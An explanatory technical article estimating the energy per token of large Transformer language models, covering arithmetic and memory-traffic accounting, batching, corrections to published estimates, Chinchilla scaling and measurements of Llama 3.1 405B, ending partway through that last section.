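# Energy per Inference of Large Transformer Language Models, and Projections to Trillions of Parameters

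## What a Transformer computes for each token, and how that becomes energy

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and predicts how it continues. Almost all current ones are Transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers first train the model by adjusting billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. They then run it for users with these numbers fixed, which is called inference. Inference takes place mostly in data centres, on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and it uses electricity for every fragment of text the model processes or generates.

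A token is a word or a piece of a word. Google reported that its products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier (cited in Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026, *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*). At the 2026 volume, each joule used per token (a joule is one watt for one second) adds about 1.2 gigawatts of continuous demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

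Published figures for "energy per inference" are hard to compare because "inference" can mean a forward pass (one run of the model over its input), a single token, or a query (one prompt and its complete answer). A 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes, so confusing a query with a forward pass can change a result by a factor of hundreds.

### Tokens, layers and weights

The model turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The list passes in turn through L layers, where L is the model's depth, and each layer replaces it with an updated list of the same length. After the last layer, one more multiplication produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

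A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's list of numbers by three matrices of weights to make a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and sums the products to get a relevance score. The scores set the proportions in which the block mixes the other tokens' values, and a fourth matrix converts the mixture back into the layer's working format. A token "attends to" the tokens whose values it mixes in, and their number, n, is the context length. Models divide this work among parallel "heads" without changing the amount of arithmetic.

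The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In the standard design, one matrix expands the token's list from d to 4d numbers, and a second shrinks it back to d.

### Counting the arithmetic

The four attention matrices have d × d entries each, or 4d² together. The two feed-forward matrices have 4d² entries each, or 8d² together. A layer therefore holds about 12d² weights, and a model with L layers has

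N ≈ 12Ld²

parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use this count and leave out the table that converts tokens to lists, along with minor terms such as biases. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, it gives 174 billion, against OpenAI's nominal 175 billion.

Passing one token through a matrix uses each entry once, in one multiplication and one addition to a running sum. Together these form a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which counts as two floating-point operations (FLOPs). A dense model uses all N of its parameters for every token, so it needs about N MACs, or 2N FLOPs, per token. Scoring the vocabulary at the end adds little in a large model. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues use, it would take 0.6 billion MACs at GPT-3's width, less than half a percent of the total.

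Attention also involves arithmetic that the parameter count misses, because it multiplies tokens with each other. The scores for n tokens take d MACs each, and mixing the n values takes another d each. That makes 2nd MACs per layer, and relative to the weight computation the share is

2nd / 12d² = n / 6d

*Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same result, giving the FLOPs for one new token as 24Ld²(1 + n/6d).

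The weight computation grows with the square of the width d but only linearly with depth. Attention grows linearly with width, so at a given context length it makes up a smaller share of a wider model's arithmetic. In GPT-3, attention would equal the weight computation at a context of 6d, or about 74,000 tokens. At the model's context limit of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 2.8% to the weight computation.

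Kaplan and colleagues put the attention term at half this size, which would move the point of equality to n = 12d. Their figure is right for the average token in a full sequence, which attends to half of the sequence because each token attends only to what precedes it. The full 2nd applies when a model is writing the next token of an answer with n tokens already behind it.

The 12d² rule is less reliable for newer models. Many have three feed-forward matrices instead of two, and narrower key and value matrices, as in the layer-by-layer count in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). The rule gives 64 billion parameters for Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers, width 8,192), which is close enough, but only 20 billion of the roughly 32 billion in Qwen3 32B (64 layers, width 5,120). Both models still use about one MAC per parameter per token, so the published parameter count is a better starting point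 when it is available.

### Prefill, decode and the traffic to memory

A Transformer answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, in one forward pass that also produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, with a separate forward pass for each, because each token depends on the one before it.

Each new token attends to all earlier tokens and so needs their keys and values. Servers store these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each token adds one key and one value per layer to the cache, and attention reads the whole cache for each new token. At 16 bits per number, a model of GPT-3's shape stores 4.7 megabytes per token. Many newer models store much less because several heads share keys and values. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With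 KV Offloading* (2026) reports 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, even though that model has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3.

The weights and the cache sit in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, which has to fetch them during every forward pass. Each weight fetched is used for every token in the prompt during prefill, but for only one token during single-user decode. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training and Inference* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this difference in terms of arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one MAC, or two FLOPs, so single-user decode has an intensity of about one FLOP per byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second but read only 3.35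 trillion bytes, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time during single-user decode. Engineers call such work memory-bound, and they call work that keeps the arithmetic units busy, as prefill usually does, compute-bound.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the server decodes many requests together and reads the weights once for all of them. Each request still has its own KV cache, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to a private notebook. The server must read each cache again at every step, so a larger batch doesn't reduce that part of the memory traffic per token. Given the H100's figures, multiplication with the weights becomes compute-bound at a batch size of about 300, but attention stays memory-bound at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also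 concludes.

The bytes that a dense model reads per generated token are therefore

(bytes of weights ÷ batch size) + (KV-cache bytes per token × n)

Niu and colleagues tested this sum against hardware counters on Nvidia's GH200, which contains an H100-class GPU. For three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the measured reads differed from the sum by less than 0.2% on average. Memory traffic for dense models with ordinary attention can therefore be predicted from a model's published dimensions and the batch size.

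Operators cannot enlarge batches indefinitely, because each extra request needs memory for its cache and larger batches slow the stream of tokens to each user. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) treats the trade-off between a lower cost per token and faster answers as the central one in serving.

### The energy equation

A simple estimate prices the arithmetic and the memory traffic separately:

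E = (energy per FLOP × FLOPs) + (energy per bit × bits moved)

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli et al., July 2026) builds an estimator on this equation. It uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit for the H100, and 0.70 and 13.11 for its predecessor, the A100. These values come from hardware measurements by Antepara and colleagues. The energy per bit includes much more than the memory chips use. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) splits the A100's figure into 4.6 picojoules for the memory itself and 8.5 for moving the bit around on the processor.

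On the H100, fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 picojoules and the MAC that uses it takes about 1. The fetch takes 180 times as much energy, so fetching and arithmetic use equal energy when a batch of 180 requests shares each fetched weight. The table applies the equation to a dense model of GPT-3's shape, decoding with 16-bit numbers at a context of 2,048 tokens.

| Batch size | Arithmetic (J per token) | Reading weights (J per token) | Reading KV cache (J per token) | Total (J per token) |
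|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 32.5 | 0.90 | 33.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 2.03 | 0.90 | 3.12 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 256 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.22 |

During decoding, the arithmetic alone would take 0.2 joules per token, but the total is 6 to 180 times that. In prefill, all 2,048 tokens of a prompt share one reading of the weights, so the same equation gives about 0.2 joules per token even for a single user.

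The rule about context length also needs qualifying, because the n/6d share leaves out the memory traffic shown in the KV-cache column. At 2,048 tokens, attention adds less than 3% to the arithmetic, but reading the cache uses almost five times as much energy as all the arithmetic. GPT-3 is an extreme case because it has a full-size cache. With a cache of 500 kilobytes per token, reading the same context would take about 0.1 joules. The cache also limits the batch size, because 256 such requests would need 2.5 terabytes of memory, seven times as much as the weights.

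The table uses 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Vartziotis and colleagues use 6, which looks like a mistake. Their supplement gives 6 as the requirement for a forward pass and cites Kaplan and colleagues, who count 2 for the forward pass and reach 6 only by adding the backward pass used in training. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each matrix. Inference has no backward pass, so the arithmetic term of the July 2026 estimator is three times too large. Its simplified version, which counts only arithmetic, gives 218 millijoules per output token for Llama 3.3 70B, but the correct coefficient of 2 gives 73.

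A second assumption has the opposite effect. Vartziotis and colleagues assume that a request fetches only a fraction of the weights from memory over its whole duration, 10% for a model of 24 billion parameters. They attribute this to on-chip caching and similar optimisations, but the A100's largest on-chip cache holds 40 megabytes, while 24 billion 16-bit weights take up 48 gigabytes. The counters of Niu and colleagues show all the weights being read from memory at every decode step. Batching reduces the traffic per request because the requests share each read, but the estimator doesn't include batch size.

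It still comes within 5 to 27% of measured energy for four model sizes between 8 and 72 billion parameters. But its memory factors were tuned to results from the same measurement study used for that comparison. With such a fit, a memory term that is too low can offset an arithmetic term that is too high, so the agreement only weakly supports either assumption. The two hardware coefficients do not depend on this fit and remain usable.

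### What the two terms leave out

A GPU also draws power for as long as it is switched on, whatever it computes. Karfakis and colleagues accordingly add a third term, static power multiplied by time. Niu and colleagues fitted an equation of similar form to measurements. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the GH200, the energy per output token came to

0.012 J + (0.119 J per gigabyte of weights) + (0.180 J per gigabyte of KV cache) + (140 W × seconds per token)

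The equation takes its gigabytes from the traffic formula above, with the weights divided by the batch size. Its average errors stayed below 2.3% on conditions not used in the fit. The time term can be large. 140 watts add 0.14 joules per token when the GPU produces 1,000 tokens per second across all its requests, and 1.4 joules when it produces 100. In one series, the energy per token rose from 0.32 to 0.61 joules when the context grew from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens. Most of the rise came from longer processing time, apparently because the serving software switched to a slower mode once sequences passed 8,192 tokens.

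Neither traffic nor time alone is enough to predict energy. On Nvidia's newer GB300, Niu and colleagues found that the worst errors rose to between 28 and 35% when they dropped the time term, and reached 11 to 29% when time was the only variable. On the A100, Karfakis and colleagues found pairs of runs that took nearly the same time but differed up to 6.6-fold in energy per GPU.

The constant in the fitted equation helps indicate whether a Transformer performs 2 or 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Arithmetic with the weights takes the same energy for every token regardless of batch size or context length, so most of that energy should appear in the constant. A model with 7 billion parameters would use 0.007 joules per token at 2 FLOPs per parameter and 0.022 at 6. The fitted constants are 0.012 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Mistral-7B, which is similar in size. For the 14-billion-parameter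 Qwen2.5, the predictions are 0.015 and 0.044, and the fitted constant is 0.018. These constants are not direct measurements of arithmetic and may include other overheads, but all three are much more consistent with 2 FLOPs per parameter than with 6.

The fitted energy for memory traffic is about 15 picojoules per bit for weights and 22 for the cache, compared with the 11.68 used for the table. Some of the gap for weights probably comes from wasted arithmetic, because a GPU multiplies matrices in fixed-size blocks and fills the unused part of a block with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that, with small batches on an A100, this padding increased the number of operations up to 64-fold for Llama 3.1 8B and took as much as a fifth of the energy above static power. Real decoding should therefore use somewhat more energy than the table shows, even before the time term is added.

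Batching still saves energy after all these corrections, though less than the weight term alone would suggest. In tests by Niu and colleagues, increasing the batch size from the smallest to the largest tested, a factor of 2 to 2.3, lowered measured energy per token by 33 to 47%.

### Units and measurement boundaries

Engineers usually report inference energy in joules per token, and companies in watt-hours per query. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so a 500-token answer at one joule per token uses about 0.14 watt-hours.

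Any such figure also depends on which equipment is counted. The narrowest measurement covers only the GPUs. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) uses this approach, partly because GPUs use most of the energy and partly because the rest of the machine varies between installations. A wider measurement covers the whole server, including its CPUs, memory and networking. The widest covers the data centre, including cooling, losses in power delivery and machines kept idle in case demand rises.

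A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Vartziotis and colleagues cite an industry survey that found an average PUE of about 1.56, meaning 0.56 joules of building overhead for every joule of computing. Multiplying a GPU-only figure by the PUE underestimates the data centre's energy use because it leaves out the rest of the server and the idle machines.

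Two GPU-only figures can also differ because they include different work in the energy per output token. Niu and colleagues start measuring after prefill, so their figure covers only decode. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) divides all the energy a server uses at full batch by the number of tokens it generates in that time, so its figure also includes the energy used to process any prompts during that period. That energy can be a large part of the total when prompts are long and answers are short.

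## GPT-2 to PaLM, and the extension to four quadrillion parameters

Between 2019 and 2022, the largest dense language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters, in OpenAI's GPT-2, to 540 billion, in Google's PaLM. In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), a group of physicists mostly at Cornell University, estimated the energy of one forward pass for most of the well-known models of those years. They wanted to know how much energy a processor that multiplies with light could save compared with digital chips. They listed the dimensions of 28 designs from seven model families and added four hypothetical dense models with 2.4 trillion, 16 trillion, 129 trillion and about 4 quadrillion parameters. The journal version (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has the same list.

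Developers have since moved on to other designs, but these models remain a good place to start because nearly all of them follow the plain GPT layout. The 12Ld² rule fits them well, and readers can reproduce the energy figures from the width, the depth and the number of tokens.

### The models and their arithmetic energy

The digital estimate multiplies the number of MACs in a pass by 300 femtojoules (fJ). Anderson and colleagues plot the results, and the table gives values recalculated from the listed dimensions for eight of the real designs and all four hypothetical ones. Each pass covers a full sequence of n tokens. The energy columns count the arithmetic with the weights, and the last column shows how much attention adds.

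| Model | Depth (L) | Width (d) | Tokens per pass (n) | Parameters by 12Ld² | Energy per pass | Energy per token | Attention adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 12 | 768 | 1,024 | 85 million | 0.026 J | 0.025 mJ | 22% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 1.47 billion | 0.45 J | 0.44 mJ | 11% |
| Megatron 8.3B | 72 | 3,072 | 2,048 | 8.15 billion | 5.0 J | 2.4 mJ | 11% |
| Turing-NLG 17B | 78 | 4,256 | 1,024 | 17.0 billion | 5.2 J | 5.1 mJ | 4.0% |
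| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 64 billion | 40 J | 19 mJ | 4.2% |
| GPT-3 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 174 billion | 107 J | 52 mJ | 2.8% |
| PaLM-like 540B | 118 | 18,432 | 2,048 | 481 billion | 296 J | 144 mJ | 1.9% |
| MT-NLG 530B | 105 | 20,480 | 2,048 | 528 billion | 325 J | 159 mJ | 1.7% |
| Hypothetical 2.4T | 120 | 40,960 | 2,048 | 2.42 trillion | 1.5 kJ | 0.72 J | 0.8% |
| Hypothetical 16T | 200 | 81,920 | 2,048 | 16.1 trillion | 9.9 kJ | 4.8 J | 0.4% |
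| Hypothetical 129T | 400 | 163,840 | 2,048 | 129 trillion | 79 kJ | 39 J | 0.2% |
| Hypothetical 4q | 800 | 655,360 | 2,048 | 4.12 quadrillion | 2.5 MJ | 1.24 kJ | 0.05% |

Nvidia developed Megatron, Microsoft developed Turing-NLG, the two companies developed MT-NLG together, and DeepMind developed Chinchilla. The 2.5 megajoules in the bottom row equal 0.7 kilowatt-hours, about what a 2-kilowatt electric heater uses in 20 minutes.

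MT-NLG illustrates how each row is calculated. The square of its width is 419 million, and each layer has 12 times that many weights, or 5.03 billion. The 105 layers have 528 billion in total. Each token requires one MAC per weight, so a pass over 2,048 tokens takes 1.08 × 10¹⁵ MACs, or 325 joules at 300 fJ per MAC. Attention requires another 84 million MACs per token in each layer (twice the sequence length times the width), which is 1.7% of the 5.03 billion. This adds 5 joules, for a total of 330.

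The attention percentages assume that every token attends to all n tokens in the sequence. GPT-style models ignore later tokens, so attention's share halves if the software skips them. The share is lower still in GPT-3, because every second layer restricts attention to nearby tokens (Brown, Mann et al., *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

Among the larger models, the rule gives clearly fewer parameters than the published count only for Chinchilla and PaLM. With the published count of 70 billion, a pass through Chinchilla would take 43 joules instead of 40. Google modified PaLM's layers, and Anderson and colleagues simplified the comparison by estimating the energy for a "PaLM-like" model, which has PaLM's dimensions but GPT-style layers and 481 billion parameters. A pass through the real PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would take 332 joules.

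### Errors in the list

At least one entry in the Cornell list is wrong. It lists the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 125 million parameters, with 32 layers of width 768, but Brown and colleagues report 12 layers. The parameter count confirms their figure, since 12 layers hold 85 million weights and the vocabulary table adds about 39 million, for a total close to 125 million. With 32 layers, the layers alone would hold 227 million weights, and a 2,048-token pass would take 0.14 joules instead of 0.05. The mistake appears in both versions of *Optical Transformers*. It overstates the smallest model's energy use by a factor of 2.7 but does not affect the figures for the large models.

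Another oddity comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (Brown and colleagues). The list and the paper both give the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 a width of 5,140, but the paper also gives it 40 attention heads of size 128, which makes 5,120. The difference changes the energy by less than 1%. The entries for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and for Chinchilla match the original papers.

### Width, depth and sequence length

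The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, while the similarly sized 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 has 24 layers of width 2,048. The same contrast appears in *mGPT* (2022), a report on a multilingual model built on the GPT-3 design. Arithmetic with the weights grows with depth and with the square of width, so halving the depth halves it and the 28% increase in width raises it by 64%. The GPT-3 model therefore needs 18% less of this arithmetic per token. Its attention arithmetic and KV cache are 36% smaller at equal context, because both grow with L × d.

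Width also accounts for most of the growth in the hypothetical models. From the PaLM-like model to the 4-quadrillion-parameter one, depth increases 6.8-fold and width 36-fold. The added width multiplies the arithmetic by 1,264. Anderson and colleagues chose these proportions by extending a trend in real models towards more width per attention head. The estimated advantage of their optical processor grows with width. The energy estimate for a digital chip depends little on the model's shape, because any dense model with 4 quadrillion parameters needs about the same number of MACs per token.

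A longer sequence raises the energy per pass in two ways. More tokens go through the weights, so the main term grows in proportion to n, and each token attends to more others, so the attention term grows with n². The first effect explains why Turing-NLG and Megatron 8.3B use nearly the same energy per pass in the table. Turing-NLG has twice the parameters and uses twice the energy per token, but its pass covers half as many tokens.

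Measurements on real GPUs broadly support the claim that energy follows parameter count. *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025) reports a nearly linear relationship between size and GPU energy per request for Pythia, a family of openly available models. Four models with different architectures but about 3 billion parameters each also used almost the same energy. Pythia 410M was an exception to the linear trend, using about as much energy as the 1-billion-parameter version. The reason may be its depth, since it has 24 layers of width 1,024, while the 1B model has 16 layers of width 2,048. Layers have to run one after another, and with matrices this small, a GPU spends much of its time on overheads that each layer repeats and that a count of MACs doesn't include.

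As models get larger, energy per query can rise faster than energy per token, because larger models also tend to write more. In *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which covers Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models gave longer responses on average, but model size had a stronger effect on generation energy than response length did.

### A pass is not a generated token

The 2.5 megajoules charted for the largest model covers all 2,048 tokens in a sequence, because the energy formula in the 2023 preprint multiplies a matrix representing all n tokens by the weights. However, the preprint describes the charted quantity as the energy of a single inference, which for a language model is supposed to mean predicting one token. This description matches the formula only if the software recomputes the entire sequence for every new token.

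With a KV cache, the software runs only the newest token through the weights. The arithmetic energy of a generated token is then the per-token figure in the table, which is smaller than the full-pass figure by a factor of 2,048 (or 1,024 for GPT-2 and Turing-NLG). For a 500-token answer from the 4-quadrillion-parameter model, the arithmetic would take 0.17 kilowatt-hours, compared with 352 kilowatt-hours if each token required a full pass.

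In the journal version, Anderson and colleagues note that caches need a lot of memory, often off the chip, and that the energy is hard to estimate in such cases. They also note that some Transformers, such as image classifiers and models that fill in missing words, don't need a cache because they process the whole input in one pass. The per-pass figures apply to these models and to the prefill phase of a chatbot, when the model reads a 2,048-token prompt.

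### Is 300 femtojoules realistic?

Anderson and colleagues attribute 300 fJ per MAC to Nvidia's A100, citing a survey of AI accelerators, but they don't give the power and speed used to calculate it. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 400 watts and 312 trillion FLOPs per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing the power by the speed gives 1.28 picojoules per FLOP, or 2.6 per MAC, which is 8.5 times their figure.

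Numerical precision does not obviously explain the gap, since both versions of the paper describe the baseline as the A100's 16-bit performance. By Nvidia's specifications, the chip gets close to 0.3 picojoules per MAC only with 4-bit integers and a format in which half the weights are zero. It can then perform a nominal 2,496 trillion operations per second, which works out to 0.32 picojoules per MAC. It is unclear whether the Cornell number was calculated this way.

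The figures differ partly because they cover different things. The 400 watts include the whole chip and its memory, while the hardware measurements that Vartziotis and colleagues use cover only the arithmetic. Those measurements give 0.70 pJ per FLOP for the A100, or 1.4 pJ per MAC, so 300 fJ per MAC seems too low by a factor of almost five even for arithmetic alone.

| Basis | Energy per MAC | GPT-3, one 2,048-token pass | Hypothetical 4q, one 2,048-token pass |
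|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical future GPU in the Cornell chart | 0.01 pJ | 3.6 J | 84 kJ |
| Cornell figure for the A100 | 0.3 pJ | 107 J | 2.5 MJ |
| A100, measured arithmetic only | 1.4 pJ | 500 J | 12 MJ |
| H100, rated power at peak 16-bit speed | 1.4 pJ | 500 J | 12 MJ |
| A100, rated power at peak 16-bit speed | 2.6 pJ | 910 J | 22 MJ |

The last row is the fairest basis for estimating the energy of a full pass on an A100. It gives 6 kilowatt-hours for the largest hypothetical model, instead of 0.7. Even that estimate is somewhat low, since GPUs rarely sustain their peak speed.

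Newer chips narrow the gap. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that digital AI hardware becomes ten times more efficient every seven years, or about 1.9 times every two years. Nvidia's H100, released two years after the A100, is rated at 700 watts and about 990 trillion FLOPs per second, which implies a similar improvement of 1.8 times. At the estimated rate, 16-bit hardware would get from the A100's 2.6 picojoules to the hypothetical future GPU's 10 femtojoules about 17 years after the A100, around 2037.

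### The missing data movement

The 300 fJ figure also excludes the energy of loading and storing data. In a footnote to the journal version, Anderson and colleagues call it generous to digital hardware because their estimate for the optical processor includes electronic memory. The omission has little effect on a full pass. Fetching one 16-bit weight on the A100 takes about 210 picojoules, according to the measurements Vartziotis and colleagues use, or 0.1 picojoules per MAC when spread over 2,048 tokens.

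When the model writes an answer for a single user, each fetched weight serves only one MAC, and the fetch takes 700 times the 300 fJ that the estimate allows. For the 4-quadrillion-parameter model, reading the weights once would take about 0.9 megajoules, compared with 1.2 kilojoules for the arithmetic in the table.

The two mistakes therefore partly cancel. Counting a full pass for every generated token gives 614 picojoules per weight (2,048 × 0.3). On an A100 without batching, the actual energy per weight is about 211 picojoules, 210 for the fetch and 1.4 for the arithmetic, so the estimate is too high by a factor of only about three. At a batch size of 256, the requests share the fetch, the actual energy falls to 2.2 picojoules, and the estimate is about 280 times too high. These totals leave out the KV cache and static power, and including them would reduce the overestimate.

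Brown and colleagues at OpenAI estimated at the time that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 can take on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 22 joules per token at about 650 tokens a page. The Cornell arithmetic gives 0.05 joules per token, about 400 times less, while a full pass per token gives 107 joules, about five times more. For a model of GPT-3's shape on an H100, the energy equation gives 33.6 joules per token without batching and 3.1 with a batch of 16. OpenAI's figure lies between these two, so it is consistent with a model that spent most of its energy reading weights for a few users at once. The agreement is only rough because Brown and colleagues don't report the batch size or which equipment they counted.

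### Short contexts and dense models

The listed models use sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, which was normal for these models but is very short today. This is the main reason attention looks negligible in the lower half of the table. At 131,072 tokens, a newly generated token in the PaLM-like model would need 1.2 times as much arithmetic for attention as for the weights. The very wide hypothetical models would be less affected, and in the largest one, a million tokens of context would add only 25%. The journal version includes a test of longer sequences, but only up to 8,192 tokens.

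All the models in the list are also dense. Many of today's trillion-parameter models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so their total parameter count does not determine how much computation each token requires.

The 2023 preprint projected that models of the four hypothetical sizes would appear in roughly 10 to 15 years if design trends continued. The largest has about 7,600 times as many parameters as PaLM, so parameter counts would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 every year. This was cautious by the standards of the time, since parameter counts had grown by a factor of about seven per year from GPT-2 to PaLM. The journal version omits the forecast. A model in the Cornell list had already broken the trend in 2022.

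### Why Chinchilla ended the race for size

Developers had built ever larger models partly because of a study by Kaplan and colleagues of how best to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a larger model and more training text. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much training text. Most large models of the following two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and MT-NLG on about half a token.

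In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of computation between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several durations and recorded which size had the lowest error at each level of computation. Second, they fixed the computation at nine levels and varied the model size. Third, they fitted a formula for the error to all the results. If the best model size grows as computation to the power a, the three methods give a = 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found.

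Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best when this schedule ends at about the same time as the training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and took the results for shorter training from the middle of long runs. These results were worse than a properly scheduled short run would have achieved, so training on less data looked less effective than it is. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data. Many of the earlier experiments also used models with under 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows somewhat more slowly at larger scales.

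The exponent matters for energy because inference arithmetic is proportional to parameter count. A model trained with ten times the computation uses 5.5 times as much arithmetic energy per token under the older rule and about 3.2 times as much under the newer one. With a thousand times the computation, the factors are roughly 155 and 32.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction against Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They estimated that, for the same training computation, the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and MT-NLG on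 most of the tasks used to compare them.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this pair of models is their only evidence at full scale. They also warn that Chinchilla may have encountered more of the test material because it was trained on more text. They think this mainly affects the tests of plain text prediction, so they give more weight to tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where Chinchilla's advantage was also large.

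Chinchilla uses less energy per token than Gopher because it has the same number of layers, 80, but is only 8,192 wide instead of 16,384. Half the width means a quarter of the weights, so both the arithmetic and reading the weights take a quarter of the energy. At the Cornell figure of 300 fJ, the arithmetic takes 19 millijoules per token in Chinchilla and 77 in Gopher.

The KV cache only halves, from 5.2 to 2.6 megabytes per token, because it grows in proportion to width. The total saving in memory traffic is therefore smaller at large batch sizes, where the cache makes up more of the traffic. At a context of 2,048 tokens, Chinchilla reads 75% fewer bytes than Gopher per generated token for a single user, but 61% fewer at a batch size of 64.

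The newer rule also makes the hypothetical models look much less plausible. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a 520-billion-parameter model, about the size of MT-NLG, is the best choice only with 60 times Gopher's training computation. A 1-trillion-parameter model would need 221 times Gopher's computation and 21 trillion tokens, and a 10-trillion-parameter model, the largest they list, would need about 22,500 times and 216 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 4-quadrillion-parameter model would need about 82 quadrillion training tokens and 2 × 10³³ FLOPs. Even at 300 fJ per MAC, the arithmetic for that training run would use about 85,000 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the world's annual electricity generation. Hoffmann and colleagues caution against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and this estimate goes far beyond their range, but it would have to be too high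 by a very large factor for such a model to be practical.

Many developers now train small models on far more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. These developers accept less efficient training in return for a model that is cheap to run.

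Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so inference takes more arithmetic in total than training once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens, about as many as Google's products together processed every hour in May 2026.

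## Llama 3.1 405B: what a large dense model uses when measured

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with downloadable weights, so outside researchers can run it and measure its energy use. It has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 406 billion parameters. The 12Ld² rule also gives 406 billion, partly by luck, because the model's larger feed-forward matrices offset its narrower keys and values.

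Llama 3.1 405B uses a median of 0.21 watt-hours of GPU energy per query on the ML.ENERGY leaderboard, a public comparison run by University of Michigan researchers. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, cite this figure for 8-bit weights and an average answer of 367 tokens. That is 756 joules per query, or about 2.1 joules per token. At 300 femtojoules per MAC, the arithmetic alone would take 0.12 joules per token, 17 times less. The 2.1-joule figure is approximate because it divides a median energy by a mean length. If a few long answers raise the mean, the true value is somewhat higher.

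The GPU was very probably Nvidia's H100. Version 3.0 of the leaderboard covers both the H100 and the newer B200, according to ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026). Oviedo and colleagues convert B200 results to H100 equivalents and note each conversion, but they don't note one for this model.

In *From Words to Watts* (2023), Samsi and colleagues published early measurements of inference energy, using GPU power readings for models up to LLaMA 65B.

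### How ML.ENERGY measures a busy server

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (January 2026) presents the group's methods and main results for 46 models that generate text, images or video. The researchers tested them on seven tasks, including chat, code completion and graduate-level science questions. They varied the batch size and the number of GPUs on both the H100 and the B200, which gave 1,858 configurations. They ran 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the chat task, which uses prompts from real users.

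The language models ran on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving them. At the start and end of a test, a server handles fewer requests than it could, which raises the energy per token, so *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* counts only the period when the batch is full. The paper describes this as a way to reproduce long-term deployment with a fixed set of prompts. The results represent a server that always has requests waiting, so they leave out the energy that real services use in quiet hours.

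### Reading 405 gigabytes for every token

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights occupy about 405 gigabytes. With the H100 coefficient of 11.68 picojoules per bit, reading them once, as every decode step requires, takes

405 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits × 11.68 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 38 J

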